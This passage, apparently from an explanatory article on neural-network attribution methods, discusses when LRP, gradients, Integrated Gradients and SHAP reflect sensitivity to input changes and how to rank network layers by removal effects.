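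The theorem therefore does not apply to these versions of LRP. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always tell from the plain gradient, but not from complete and linear methods, whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in an input. LRP-0 contains the same information for any nonzero input.

A method that escapes the theorem may still do poorly on larger changes. The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were close to random on images. The researchers did not test LRP, but LRP-0 would probably do no better than the gradient, since its scores have the same sign as the gradient when the inputs are positive.

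Removing a layer is different from slightly changing an input. In the example with one input, the attributions of 3 and −4 don't measure the effect of small changes, but they do give the exact effect of setting the input to zero, which would lower the output by 3 in one network and raise it by 4 in the other. A complete method no longer guarantees this when there are several inputs that interact. LRP-0 is reliable for a small reduction in a block's output, but not necessarily for removing the block.

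Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly to carry it out. This can be slow for input features. In one of their examples, testing whether a model responds to any of ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs. A network has far fewer layers than an image has pixels, and measuring the effect of removing each of 32 blocks takes only 32 runs per input. The case for measuring effects directly is therefore much stronger for ranking layers than for making heatmaps, unless there are too many inputs or combinations of layers to test.

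*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. The computer-checked proof relies on the fact that equally good models can differ in which feature matters more. The theorem does not directly affect a ranking of the layers in one fixed network. But neighbouring layers of a residual network often carry similar information, and retraining could easily change which of them the network relies on. Someone who updates a model should therefore rank its layers again before reusing the old selection.
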